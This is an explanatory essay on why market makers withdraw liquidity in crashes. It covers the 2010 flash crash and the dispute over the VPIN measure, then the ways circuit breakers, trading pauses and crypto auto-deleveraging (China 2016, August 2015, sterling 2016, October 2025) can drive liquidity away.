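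When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010) says the pause let participants supply the missing liquidity, and that this led to the afternoon's rally. The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the order of events supports it. The mutual fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, most of them into a rising market. A shortage of willing buyers therefore seems to explain the low better than the size of the sale alone.

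There are good reasons to think the pause helped the recovery. For five seconds nobody could trade against a slow trader's outdated offer, and the auction let buyers return together, which may have spared them the losses that buyers take when they return alone in Aldridge's model. But a single recovery isn't enough to establish how much the pause contributed, since a fall of more than 5% in under five minutes might have attracted buyers anyway.

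### The second collapse

Many firms that supplied liquidity in shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. The fall in the index triggered these pauses at about 2:45 p.m., and staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some firms widened their spreads, some offered smaller quantities, and a significant number stopped trading completely. Others went back to trading by hand and could cover only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

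The regulators looked separately at 12 high-frequency firms in the stock market. Six scaled back at some point after the indices reached their lows. Two of these largely stopped at about 2:47 and stayed inactive for the rest of the day, while the other four cut back for one to 21 minutes.

Another group of firms normally fills small investors' orders from its own holdings instead of sending them to an exchange. During the crash, many of these firms sent most or all of the orders to the exchanges, where buyers were already scarce. The orders included many stop orders that falling prices had triggered.

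Some orders met stub quotes. A market maker required to quote at all times could comply by bidding a cent or asking $100,000, without expecting anyone to accept. Once the serious bids were gone, a program instructed to sell at any price sold for a cent. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from roughly $30 to $0.01 in seven seconds, and Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, dropped from around $60 to $39, according to Nautilus.

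Over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from those prices, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close. About 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, hold a collection of assets and trade as shares. Such a fund is hard to quote when the prices of its assets are in doubt, as Cespa and Foucault's model would suggest.

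Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that the splitting of trading among many venues helps to explain which securities had extreme price moves. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. Its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size did not halt trading if it came after 2:30 p.m. In June, exchanges introduced short pauses for individual shares, the first of several rule changes.

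### Why firms stopped

The interviews are the most direct evidence of motive. Firms gave the regulators several reasons for pausing, cutting back or staying out.

| Reported concern | Why it discouraged trading | Did it involve suspicion of a better-informed trader? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices had moved past a preset limit | The program stopped until staff could check conditions | No, the limit responded only to prices |
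| Losses and limits on risk | The firm could not safely take a larger position | No |
| Prices on the screen might be wrong | The firm could not tell what its quotes should be | Partly, if other firms had better data |
| Exchanges might cancel trades | The firm could lose one half of a pair of trades | No |
| Computers might not cope with the volume | Orders could arrive or disappear too late | Partly, if faster firms could exploit the delay |
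| A disaster might have occurred | Sellers might be reacting to news that the firm had not heard | Yes |

The fear of an unknown disaster fits adverse selection best. Some firms said they suspected a cataclysmic event because prices fell in so many types of security at once. Anyone selling might have heard the news, so the firms did not have to identify a particular better-informed seller.

Doubts about data are harder to classify. A firm that distrusts its own data may only fear making a mistake. But if its data are late and another firm's are not, the other firm is better informed in the ordinary sense and can trade against the first firm's outdated quotes. The interviews do not distinguish between these two worries.

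The worry about cancelled trades discouraged buying where buyers were most needed, and it had nothing to do with anyone's information. Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40, and a firm later bought it for $15 and sold it for $25. The exchanges would cancel the purchase because its price was more than 60% below $40, but the sale would stand. The firm would then owe a share it no longer had. If it had to buy one at $40, it would lose $15 instead of making $10. The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off only after the close, so no firm could have known during the crash which trades would stand.

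The mutual fund company knew how many contracts it still had to sell, but it was not selling because of private information about the value of American companies. The number of contracts left mattered a great deal to a high-frequency trader hoping to resell within a minute, so the company's orders were toxic flow for such a buyer. A buyer who could wait until 3:08 could learn almost nothing from them.

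Another trader may have deliberately encouraged false suspicion. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who worked from London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Such orders make selling interest look greater than it is, but whether his contributed much to this crash remains disputed.

### Measuring toxic flow

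Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, explain the crash mainly by adverse selection. They say that toxic order flow increased in the hours and days before the crash, and that the crash might not have happened if the firms supplying liquidity had stayed in the market. Their evidence comes from VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading.

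VPIN is based on the idea that informed traders all trade on the same side of the market, selling, for example, when they know bad news. Uninformed buyers and sellers trade for unrelated reasons, so their orders roughly cancel out. A persistent imbalance between buying and selling may therefore indicate how much of the trading is informed.

To compute VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as a fiftieth of an average day. For each bucket the analyst estimates how much of the volume came from buyers who accepted existing offers to sell, and how much from sellers who accepted existing offers to buy. With n buckets of size V,

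VPIN = (sum of |buys − sells| over the last n buckets) / (n × V).

Suppose four buckets of 1,000 contracts each contain 500, 450, 300 and 600 buys. Their imbalances are 0, 100, 400 and 200, so VPIN is 700/4,000, or 17.5%. If the next bucket has 100 buys and 900 sells, its imbalance of 800 replaces the oldest bucket's 0, and VPIN rises to 37.5%. Under the break-even rule, a market maker that used VPIN as its estimate of informed trading would more than double its half-spread if the informed customers' advantage stayed the same.

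The same jump would occur if one pension fund needed cash and sold 800 contracts more than other traders bought. VPIN therefore cannot distinguish a large uninformed seller from a crowd of informed ones. This is a serious limitation for 6 May, when there was a very large uninformed seller. It is a weaker objection to the idea that market makers left, because they could not distinguish the two either.

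The analyst also needs to sort trades into buys and sells. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, introduced bulk volume classification, which divides the volume of a short interval according to its price change:

share of buys = Φ(price change / typical price change).

In Aldridge's formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. If the price does not change, the method counts half the volume as buys. It counts 84% after a rise of the typical size and 16% after an equal fall.

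*VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*, by Andersen and Bondarenko, reproduces remarks in which López de Prado told reporters that VPIN could have warned of the crash two hours ahead. He thought it would work much better than a price-based circuit breaker, which would act only once the trouble had spread. He and his co-authors also proposed a futures contract tied to VPIN, so that market makers could monitor toxic flow and insure themselves against it without leaving the market. According to Imperial College London, they had patented the measure, and regulators were considering it as a trigger.

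### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rejected most of these claims. They found that VPIN was a poor predictor of short-run volatility and that it reached its all-time high after the crash. A measure that peaks after prices collapse may be recording the collapse rather than predicting it. They attributed most of VPIN's remaining predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity.

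A simplified example shows how such a link can arise. Suppose the price alternately rises and falls by its typical amount each minute. In a quiet market, a bucket takes eight minutes to fill. The method counts 84% of the volume as buys in four of those minutes and 16% in the other four, so the bucket looks balanced. If trading speeds up eightfold while the price pattern and the mix of traders stay the same, each bucket fills in one minute. Every bucket is then counted as 84% buys or 84% sells, and VPIN rises from 0 to 68%.

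The speeds in this example are close to those of the real E-mini. In the three days before the crash, an average of about 2.4 million contracts traded per session of just under seven hours, so a fiftieth of a day's volume took about eight minutes to trade. At the rate of 2:45 to 2:50 on 6 May, the same volume took less than a minute. The price fell steeply at the time, so some of the imbalance was surely real, but heavy trading alone could have enlarged the reading.

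Andersen and Bondarenko later added that a perfect classification of trades as buys or sells gives results opposite to the published ones. The strength of this objection depends on what the classification is for. Exact records should identify who accepted whose offer better than bulk classification, which estimates this from prices. But informed traders can also post an offer and wait for someone else to accept it, and exact records then count the trade on the wrong side. Easley and his co-authors defend bulk classification as more useful in high-frequency markets.

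In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reply that they do not advocate the method their critics attack and never performed the analysis their critics dispute. They also say that independent research supports them. Neither side has persuaded the other, but VPIN is a weak basis for deciding why market makers left in May 2010 because its behaviour reverses with the classification method.

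Even an undisputed early rise in VPIN would show only that orders had become one-sided, not that particular market makers noticed this and left because of it. They could not have been watching VPIN itself, which was published after the crash. They might have inferred something similar from their own losses or private estimates, but in the interviews firms spoke mainly of price moves, losses, data and cancelled trades.

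### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using data that included both sides' account numbers. The regulators had used an early version of this work, so its agreement with their report on the futures market is not independent confirmation. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, the researchers identified those that traded regularly while holding little inventory. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, as Market Makers. None of these accounts had any duty to keep quoting.

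The High Frequency Traders' share of volume fell from 34% over the previous three days to 29% on 6 May, and the Market Makers' share fell from 10.5% to 9%. But total volume more than doubled, so both groups traded more contracts than usual over the whole day. Some Market Maker accounts did not trade at all that day.

Inventory limits may explain much of the fall, even if no trader suspected a better-informed counterpart. During the decline, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. The combined holdings of the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so at their usual limits they could have absorbed less than a fifth of the imbalance. Most of the rest went to other traders, some of whom were probably selling shares at the same time. The price would have had to fall to attract more buyers even if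 every market maker had kept trading.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the two groups changed how they traded as the price fell. They measured, second by second, how each group's inventory moved with current and recent price changes. During the fall, this relationship differed significantly from that of the previous days for Market Makers but not for High Frequency Traders. They consider this consistent with theories in which market makers choose how much to participate, and note that the regulators also found fewer Market Makers active during parts of the crash.

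The study also found evidence that slow market makers had good reason to fear High Frequency Traders. On the three days before the crash, these traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted existing offers, but their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the best ask rose and 15% once it had risen. Prices also tended to move in their favour in the second after they traded. When they had bought by accepting offers, the move was about a fifth of the E-mini's smallest price step. The researchers interpret this as quote sniping, in which fast traders take outdated offers before slower market makers can change them.

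Some customers in the E-mini were better informed, but their advantage lasted seconds and concerned the next price, not the value of American companies. They were present on calm days too. On 6 May, prices moved further and for longer after their sales, which would have made dealing with them more expensive and could have driven out some slower market makers. The study cannot test that directly because its data contain only completed trades, so a market maker that cancelled its orders at 2:44 looks the same as one whose orders nobody accepted.

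### Broken links between markets

Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of E-mini contracts with buyers in other markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest in *The flash crash* that this link failed. Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, explains that prices for the same shares had drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash. The shares where gaps first appeared were also the first to crash.

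At the widest point, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding. Arbitrageurs can normally profit easily from such a gap between two claims on the same index, so its survival means that they were unable or unwilling to do so. The large seller was left with only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken link between the markets cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the sale.

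This order of events fits a cascade in which one group's withdrawal worsens conditions for the next. When arbitrageurs stop trading, market makers in the E-mini have to hold what they buy for longer, and they can no longer use SPY to judge the E-mini's value. But the paper describes its evidence as only suggestive. The same gaps would appear if a technical fault had disconnected the venues, or if arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits.

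### Was it a cascade of defensive withdrawal?

Participants almost certainly withdrew. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported an early finding that many active futures traders had pulled out between 2:30 and 2:45, and firms in the stock market told regulators that they had withdrawn too. The loss of depth in the E-mini somewhat overstates the withdrawal, because waiting orders also disappear when someone trades against them.

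Suspicion of better-informed traders was one of several reasons for withdrawing, and the interviews do not show for how many firms it was decisive. In the stock market, the automatic pauses came first, and a program that stops after a large price fall does so without assessing whether other traders are better informed. Its designers may have chosen the limit because large falls often follow news that they have missed. If so, they built their suspicion into the program long before 6 May, and it would have stopped whether or not that suspicion was justified that afternoon.

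The hardest part to settle is whether one withdrawal caused the next. Suppose ten firms have programs that pause after falls of 3%, 3.2%, 3.4% and so on up to 4.8%, and each departure lowers the price by another 0.2%. An initial fall of 3% removes the first firm, whose exit removes the second, and so on until all ten are gone. If all ten programs instead had a limit of 3%, the firms would leave together, without one exit causing another. Either way, the market empties within moments, so telling the two cases apart would require knowing each firm's limit and exactly when it cancelled its orders.

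The regulators' own lesson fits simultaneous exits more closely. They observed that many firms have their own versions of a trading pause, and that one firm's pause may do little harm but many at once can create a liquidity crisis. The best-documented case of one firm's retreat causing difficulties for another involves small investors' orders. Firms that had been filling these orders internally protected themselves by sending them to the exchanges, adding a flood of sell orders to markets that had already lost many of their buyers. Even in this case, the record shows that conditions worsened for the remaining market makers, but not how many left as a result.

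## Emergency rules that drove liquidity away

After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges adopted new rules that stop or limit trading for everyone at once. A common rule is more predictable than dozens of private limits, but it gives participants new reasons to leave. They may fear that a halt will trap them in a position they want to sell. They may also lose the market they use to hedge, or offset the risk of, trades they have just made. In four later episodes, a rule meant to protect a market may have driven participants out of it.

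### The US rules in 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Reference price | Effect | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Previous day's close | All shares and options stop for at least 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Auction in each share on its main exchange |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Best offer stays at the lower band, or best bid at the upper band, for 15 seconds | Average trade price over the previous five minutes | One share stops for at least five minutes | Auction on the main exchange, within limits that can widen every five minutes |
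| Overnight bands | No automatic halt | Closing price and last price at 7:45 p.m. | No trades more than 20% beyond the reference prices | After a halt ordered by the main exchange, not before the night session ends |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breaker can each halt trading only once a day. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), participants can enter, change and cancel orders for the reopening auction during a halt. A stock that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. does not trade until the closing auction.

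Limit Up-Limit Down applies to each stock separately. For stocks priced above $3, the bands are normally 5% above and below the reference price if the stock is in the S&P 500, and 10% for most others. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a $25 stock, which can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer drops to $23.75 and nobody accepts or cancels it within 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops on every exchange.

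Because the reference follows the price, whether this rule takes effect depends on how fast a share falls. A share that lost 1% every five minutes could fall by more than a fifth in two hours without a pause, but the market-wide rule would eventually stop a slow decline in the index.

NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* explains how trading in a share resumes. After a pause caused by selling, the auction on the main exchange may set a price up to 5% below the band that the sellers reached, which puts the floor at $22.56 in the example. If there are still too many sellers at that price, the pause lasts another five minutes and the floor drops to $21.38. The floor can keep dropping by the same amount until enough buyers appear. Other exchanges have to wait for the main exchange to reopen the share.

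Most shares that touch a price band recover without a pause. In 2025, the LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 times when a quote reached a band and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. The committee saw no need to change the bands, but these counts cannot show whether trading was easier afterwards.

Market makers' withdrawal does not automatically trigger a pause. If the best bid drops below the lower band while the best offer remains inside, the share enters a "straddle state", and its main exchange may pause trading but doesn't have to. More than a million such states occurred in 2025. The committee treats them as a sign of wide quotes, which are common when trading opens.

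The overnight bands are new. On 6 December, ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major exchanges would start night trading, mostly to serve overseas investors. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes night trading as historically less liquid, with wider spreads. A share that reaches a band can keep trading within it. If its main exchange orders a halt, trading resumes only after the night session, when there are likely to be more buyers.

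### The rush before a halt

A seller who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that selling early can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

The following numbers are illustrative. A fund has to sell 100 units over two hours. Selling x units in one hour lowers the average price it receives in that hour by x cents, so the cost in dollars is 0.01x². Selling 50 units in each hour costs $50 altogether, compared with $100 for selling everything at once. Now suppose that a halt will prevent sales in the second hour with probability p, and that each unit left unsold costs the fund $3. It should choose its first-hour sales, x, to minimise

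0.01x² + (1 − p) × 0.01(100 − x)² + 3p(100 − x).

The fund sells 50 units in the first hour if a halt is impossible, 61 if the chance of a halt is 20%, and 83 if the chance is 50%. The extra sales push the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which gives other sellers more reason to hurry.

Subrahmanyam also considers a main market with a circuit breaker and a smaller "satellite" market for the same asset. Traders who fear a halt in the main market may move their trading, and the liquidity it provides, to the satellite market.

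*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which optimists borrow to buy shares from pessimists. While the market is open, optimists can repay part of their loans whenever the price falls. They can't do this during a halt, and bad news could wipe out their capital before trading resumes. So before a halt begins, they sell everything they bought with borrowed money. When the price reaches the level that triggers the halt, it therefore reflects only what pessimists are willing to pay, and the market reaches that level sooner than it otherwise would.

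Economists call this pull towards the trigger the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues find that volatility rises sharply as the trigger approaches, and they report market data consistent with this. They do not conclude that circuit breakers are always harmful, because halts prevent both risk sharing and speculation based on mistaken beliefs. The overall effect depends on which kind of trading is more common.

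These traders fear the halt and the sales of others who fear it, even if they don't suspect that anyone is better informed. Morris and Shin's short-term traders fear one another's loss limits in much the same way.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the breaker halted trading that day. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

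As Chen and colleagues recount, the index reached the 5% level that afternoon, then the 7% level after about seven minutes of trading following the halt. On 7 January it passed both levels again, and the whole session, including the halt, lasted about half an hour. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect.

Here withdrawal mainly meant selling shares or declining to buy them. The second trigger was so close to the first that anyone still holding shares when the market reopened had little time to sell. Chinese rules also barred investors from reselling shares on the day they bought them, which made buying after the first halt unattractive. A rush to sell is a natural explanation for those seven minutes, and in such a rush each sale gives others a reason to sell.

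But investors also had bad news to react to. A manufacturing survey had been weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. After the regulator removed the breaker, the CSI 300 still fell by about 5% on 11 January, and it lost roughly a fifth of its value over the month. The breaker probably sped up the two earlier falls, but it doesn't explain why investors wanted to sell. Index prices also don't show whether anyone suspected better-informed sellers.

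### Why a pause might bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991) argue for trading halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. When heavy selling overwhelms a market, buyers do not know what price they will pay. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $95 and the last reported price is $90. Buying at a guaranteed $90 would gain $5. If the actual price could be anything from $80 to $100, the average gain is still $5, but the investor might pay more than $95, so a cautious one may stay out. The price then depends on fewer buyers and becomes harder to predict, which may discourage others.

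This would be a cascade of withdrawals without any private information. A trading pause can interrupt it by giving the exchange time to publish the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and an auction can then match them at one price. An investor could also avoid overpaying by setting a maximum price, as trading programs usually do. But an order waiting at a fixed price is exposed to faster traders when news arrives.

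The five-second pause of May 2010 and the US market-wide halts of March 2020 both fit this account. Fortune (2020) reported that on 9 March the S&P 500 fell 7% within about four minutes of the opening, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% fall also stopped trading on 12, 16 and 18 March. The index did not reach the second trigger, a 13% fall, on any of these days. The first two US triggers are six percentage points apart, three times the gap in China, so American investors had less reason to fear that a second halt would follow within minutes.

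A working group of the exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the March halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody could observe how the same days would have gone without halts. According to an SEC document, exchanges must analyse any future market-wide halt within six months.

When the London Stock Exchange pauses continuous trading in a volatile share to hold a five-minute auction, traders largely stop trading it on other British venues too, according to a Financial Conduct Authority study reported by Markets Media. Large volumes then trade in the auction, and depth and spreads return to normal fairly quickly afterwards.

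American studies are less favourable. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts with periods in which prices had moved similarly without one. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison periods and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Exchange officials had often called those halts because they expected news, so the news may account for some of the difference. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examined the automatic pauses introduced after 2010. It found that pauses interrupt price trends and help prices reflect information, but that volatility and spreads increase afterwards, so a pause can improve prices without making market makers more willing to trade.

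### Missing prices on 24 August 2015

A market-wide halt stops trading in related shares together, but a rule that halts only some of them can leave market makers without prices and hedges they need. This happened on a large scale on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia spread to other markets.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff study of that morning. Before the stock market opened, the E-mini futures contract fell to its limit of 5% below Friday's close, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. This left market makers without their most actively traded guide to the S&P 500 while they prepared their opening quotes. SPY, the large fund that tracks the index, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price, and it closed down 4.2%.

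Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products, most of them funds, accounted for 1,058 of these pauses. Those 1,058 pauses affected 327 products, an average of about three each, and four fifths of all exchange-traded products had none.

Many shares also opened late. The New York Stock Exchange uses human market makers to help open shares on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 shares. The rest could trade elsewhere, but the missing opening prices still made funds harder to value. Suppose trading has stopped in three of a fund's ten equally weighted shares, and each could reopen up to 10% away from its last price. The fund's value is then uncertain by up to 3%, many times a normal spread. A market maker that buys the fund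 also can't hedge by selling those three shares.

If it responds by lowering its bid, the fund's price may reach a band, which halts trading in the fund too. Others who used the fund as a hedge or a guide then face the same problem. This resembles Cespa and Foucault's loop between related assets, except that the rule removes a price instead of making it noisier.

Market makers pulled back. The SEC staff found that quoted depth in the opening minutes was over 70% lower than usual for the largest companies and over 90% lower for exchange-traded products. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, report that the average number of SPY shares available at the best prices fell from 23,316 in July to 4,978 that day. Meanwhile, share volume from orders to buy or sell at any price was more than six times its July level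 on the New York Stock Exchange in the first half hour. As in 2010, firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent many of those orders to exchanges.

Wilson and colleagues wrote for the exchange's parent group, which had hired the consultancy McKinsey to interview market participants. Many market makers said that rules or risk controls had kept them from buying as much as they wanted. They cited the futures limits, pauses in shares they needed for hedging, the chance that exchanges would cancel trades, and limits on short selling (the sale of borrowed shares). The short-selling limits took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day. They prevented short sellers from selling at the best available bid, which a market maker would want to do to hedge quickly.

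Some market makers also feared a market-wide halt, as the theory of a rush would suggest. No halt came, partly because some shares opened late in New York and the official index still used Friday's closing prices for them. The index therefore fell by only 5.2%, while the shares held by SPY, valued at current prices, fell by 8%. At current prices, the index would probably have passed the 7% trigger for a halt.

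Wilson and colleagues do not list suspicion of better-informed sellers among the main reasons. Their interviews are useful evidence about motives, but market makers had an incentive to blame the rules rather than their own caution. The exchange also had an interest in the outcome, and the report calls the exchange's slow openings at most a secondary factor.

It is hard to tell how much of the withdrawal the pauses caused, because withdrawal also causes pauses. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in funds to a jump in trading volume and a retreat by liquidity providers. A fund whose market makers leave before its price reaches a band looks the same in a daily total as one whose market makers leave because of a pause.

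SPY, VOO and IVV all follow the S&P 500. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), spreads on SPY and VOO were about six times wider than on the next five trading days. IVV had two trading pauses, and between them its spread reached more than 250 times its usual level. Market makers in IVV could have watched and traded the E-mini during that time, and its spread was only about 50% wider than usual. A lack of information about the index therefore cannot by itself explain why IVV fared so much worse. The first pause may have made market makers afraid of another, or the original shortage of buyers may have continued.

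The pauses were probably one of several causes of withdrawal. QQQ, a fund of Nasdaq shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all of those shares had opened on time. Options on SPY had average spreads of $4.22 in the first half hour, compared with 33 cents on later days, although trading in SPY never stopped.

### Reopening as another source of withdrawal

A halt gives buyers time to return, but they must choose to take part in the reopening. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who headed a brokerage firm, told the committee that market makers had often stayed out of the reopening auctions on 24 August, and that this kept the cycle of pauses going. This was his opinion, but the auction rules make it plausible.

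NYSE Arca, where most of the funds had their main listing, limited how far a reopening price could move from the last price. Prices in its auctions were less scattered than those on other exchanges, but many orders went unfilled, The Trade reported. If a fund could reopen no lower than $38 and most buyers wanted to pay $36, the remaining sellers would push the price down as soon as continuous trading began, and another pause could follow. Such a limit could also delay a recovery after the price had fallen too far.

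Exchanges also handled trading pauses differently. In 2015, if a share's main exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it anyway. Some exchanges returned waiting orders to brokers, while others kept them. ICI, the fund industry's association, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the pauses had worked and the uncoordinated reopenings were at fault. That view suited the association because it cleared the funds of blame, but regulators and exchanges did change the reopening rules. Under the reform described in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016), other exchanges normally wait for the main exchange, and nobody may resume trading without price bands. The same reform introduced the gradually widening auction limits, with extra time at each step.

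Some market makers stayed in the market on 24 August. At the New York Stock Exchange, market makers assigned to particular shares must help open trading in them. They committed 6.4 times as much money as usual to that day's opening auctions, according to the exchange's own data. Their duty, and the privileges that come with it, may explain why they behaved differently from firms that were free to leave.

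### A futures pause and the fall of sterling

On 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London, the pound fell from about $1.26 to as low as $1.15 before returning to $1.24, The Independent reported. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributes the fall to several causes, giving most weight to the time of day and to automatic trading that made the fall larger, including hedging by firms that had sold options.

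For instance, a bank may have sold a customer the right to sell pounds at $1.25. As the pound falls toward and below that price, the customer becomes more likely to use the option, and the bank sells pounds to offset its growing expected loss. Its sales push the pound lower, so other banks with similar options have to sell as well. Each sale can cause the next, though none of the banks is selling because of a view about Britain's economy.

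Most currency trading takes place directly between banks and their customers, in what traders call the cash market. Sterling futures trade on an exchange, where an automatic rule paused trading during sterling's fall in 2016. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that the pause may have reduced liquidity in the cash market, because some market makers are thought to use futures prices to set their quotes.

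A pause in futures trading apparently helped in May 2010, but it stopped the market where the large seller was trading. In 2016, people could keep selling pounds in the cash market during the futures pause, while market makers there had lost a source of prices. Those market makers had to quote worse terms, rely on other information or stop quoting. Any that relied on a rival's quotes instead would have lost those too when the rival left.

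Bank Underground reports that some firms temporarily stopped making markets. It says another possible reason is that the staff on duty at that hour had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. The blog says it is hard to know how much weight each explanation deserves. Sterling had been falling since the vote to leave the European Union, so market makers may also have wondered whether sellers had heard political news. But the official explanations concern hedging, risk limits and the time of day. A protective rule could plausibly have caused withdrawal in this episode, though there is little direct evidence of how many firms it affected.

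### Lost hedges in the cryptocurrency crash of 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, at about 20:50 UTC, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The US stock market had already closed for the weekend, but cryptocurrencies trade at all hours and have no common circuit breaker. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 earlier in the day to below $105,000. Many smaller coins lost a far larger share of their value, including the three whose worst hour appears in Aldridge's data.

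Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders with long positions gain when the price rises, and those with short positions gain when it falls. Both put up margin, often a small part of the position's value. If a trader's margin is nearly exhausted, the exchange liquidates the position, closing it by trading in the market. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

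An exchange can pay winning traders only from what losing traders have put up and from its own reserves. When a losing position is too large to sell and the reserves cannot cover the shortfall, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side, even if their owners want to keep them. Exchanges call this auto-deleveraging. It protects the exchange from bankruptcy and avoids dumping more contracts on a market with no buyers.

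A profitable position may be one half of a hedge. Suppose a market maker buys 100 coins from anxious customers at $100 on exchange A and opens a short position of 100 coins at the same price on exchange B. When the price falls to $85, the market maker has lost $1,500 on A and gained $1,500 on B. Another trader on B is long from $100 and has only $10 of margin per coin, which runs out at $90. If B cannot sell that trader's position at $90 or better and has no reserves left, it closes the market maker's short position at $90. The market maker receives $1,000 instead of $1,500 and still owns 100 coins on A, now without a hedge, so it loses another $1,500 if the price falls to $70.

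To avoid that loss, the market maker can sell its coins on A, which adds to the fall there, or look for a new hedge on another exchange. Either way, it has good reason to stop buying from customers. In auto-deleveraging, exchanges commonly close the positions with the largest profits and the most borrowing first, so after a steep fall a market maker's short position may be among the first closed. Market makers who expect this may withdraw before it happens. Auto-deleveraging leaves them with only one half of a pair, which is what firms worried cancelled trades would do in 2010.

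Chitra (2025) reports in *Autodeleveraging* that Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, forcibly closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Traders and data companies reported that many market makers removed their quotes while prices were falling fastest. The forced closings may have driven them away, but a market without quotes also leads to forced closings, and the two happened within minutes of each other. Showing which came first would require matching each market maker's lost hedges with when it cancelled its quotes. Hyperliquid's records are public, but the other half of a hedge is often on a private exchange.

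Market makers had other reasons to leave. They might have had enough money in total but been unable to move it quickly from an exchange where they were winning to one where they were losing. Collateral also became unreliable. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, a token called USDe that was meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had used it as margin then appeared to have much less collateral. Binance later paid about $283 million to compensate users who had lost money on USDe and two other tokens.

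### Did one trader know about the tariff?

Shortly before the announcement, an account on Hyperliquid built up very large short positions in the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. Commentators estimated its profit at $160 million to $200 million, and many suspected that its owner had known about the tariff in advance. Online investigators linked the account to a person who said the money belonged to clients and denied any connection with the Trump family.

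The public blockchain shows when the account opened the positions and roughly how much they earned, but not what the owner knew. The timing is consistent with advance knowledge, but public news also favoured a bet on falling prices. China had tightened its controls on rare-earth exports the day before, and Trump had publicly threatened a "massive increase" in tariffs about six hours before the announcement. Observers also picked out this account because it had won. Among the many large accounts that bet on price moves every day, a few will have excellent timing by luck.

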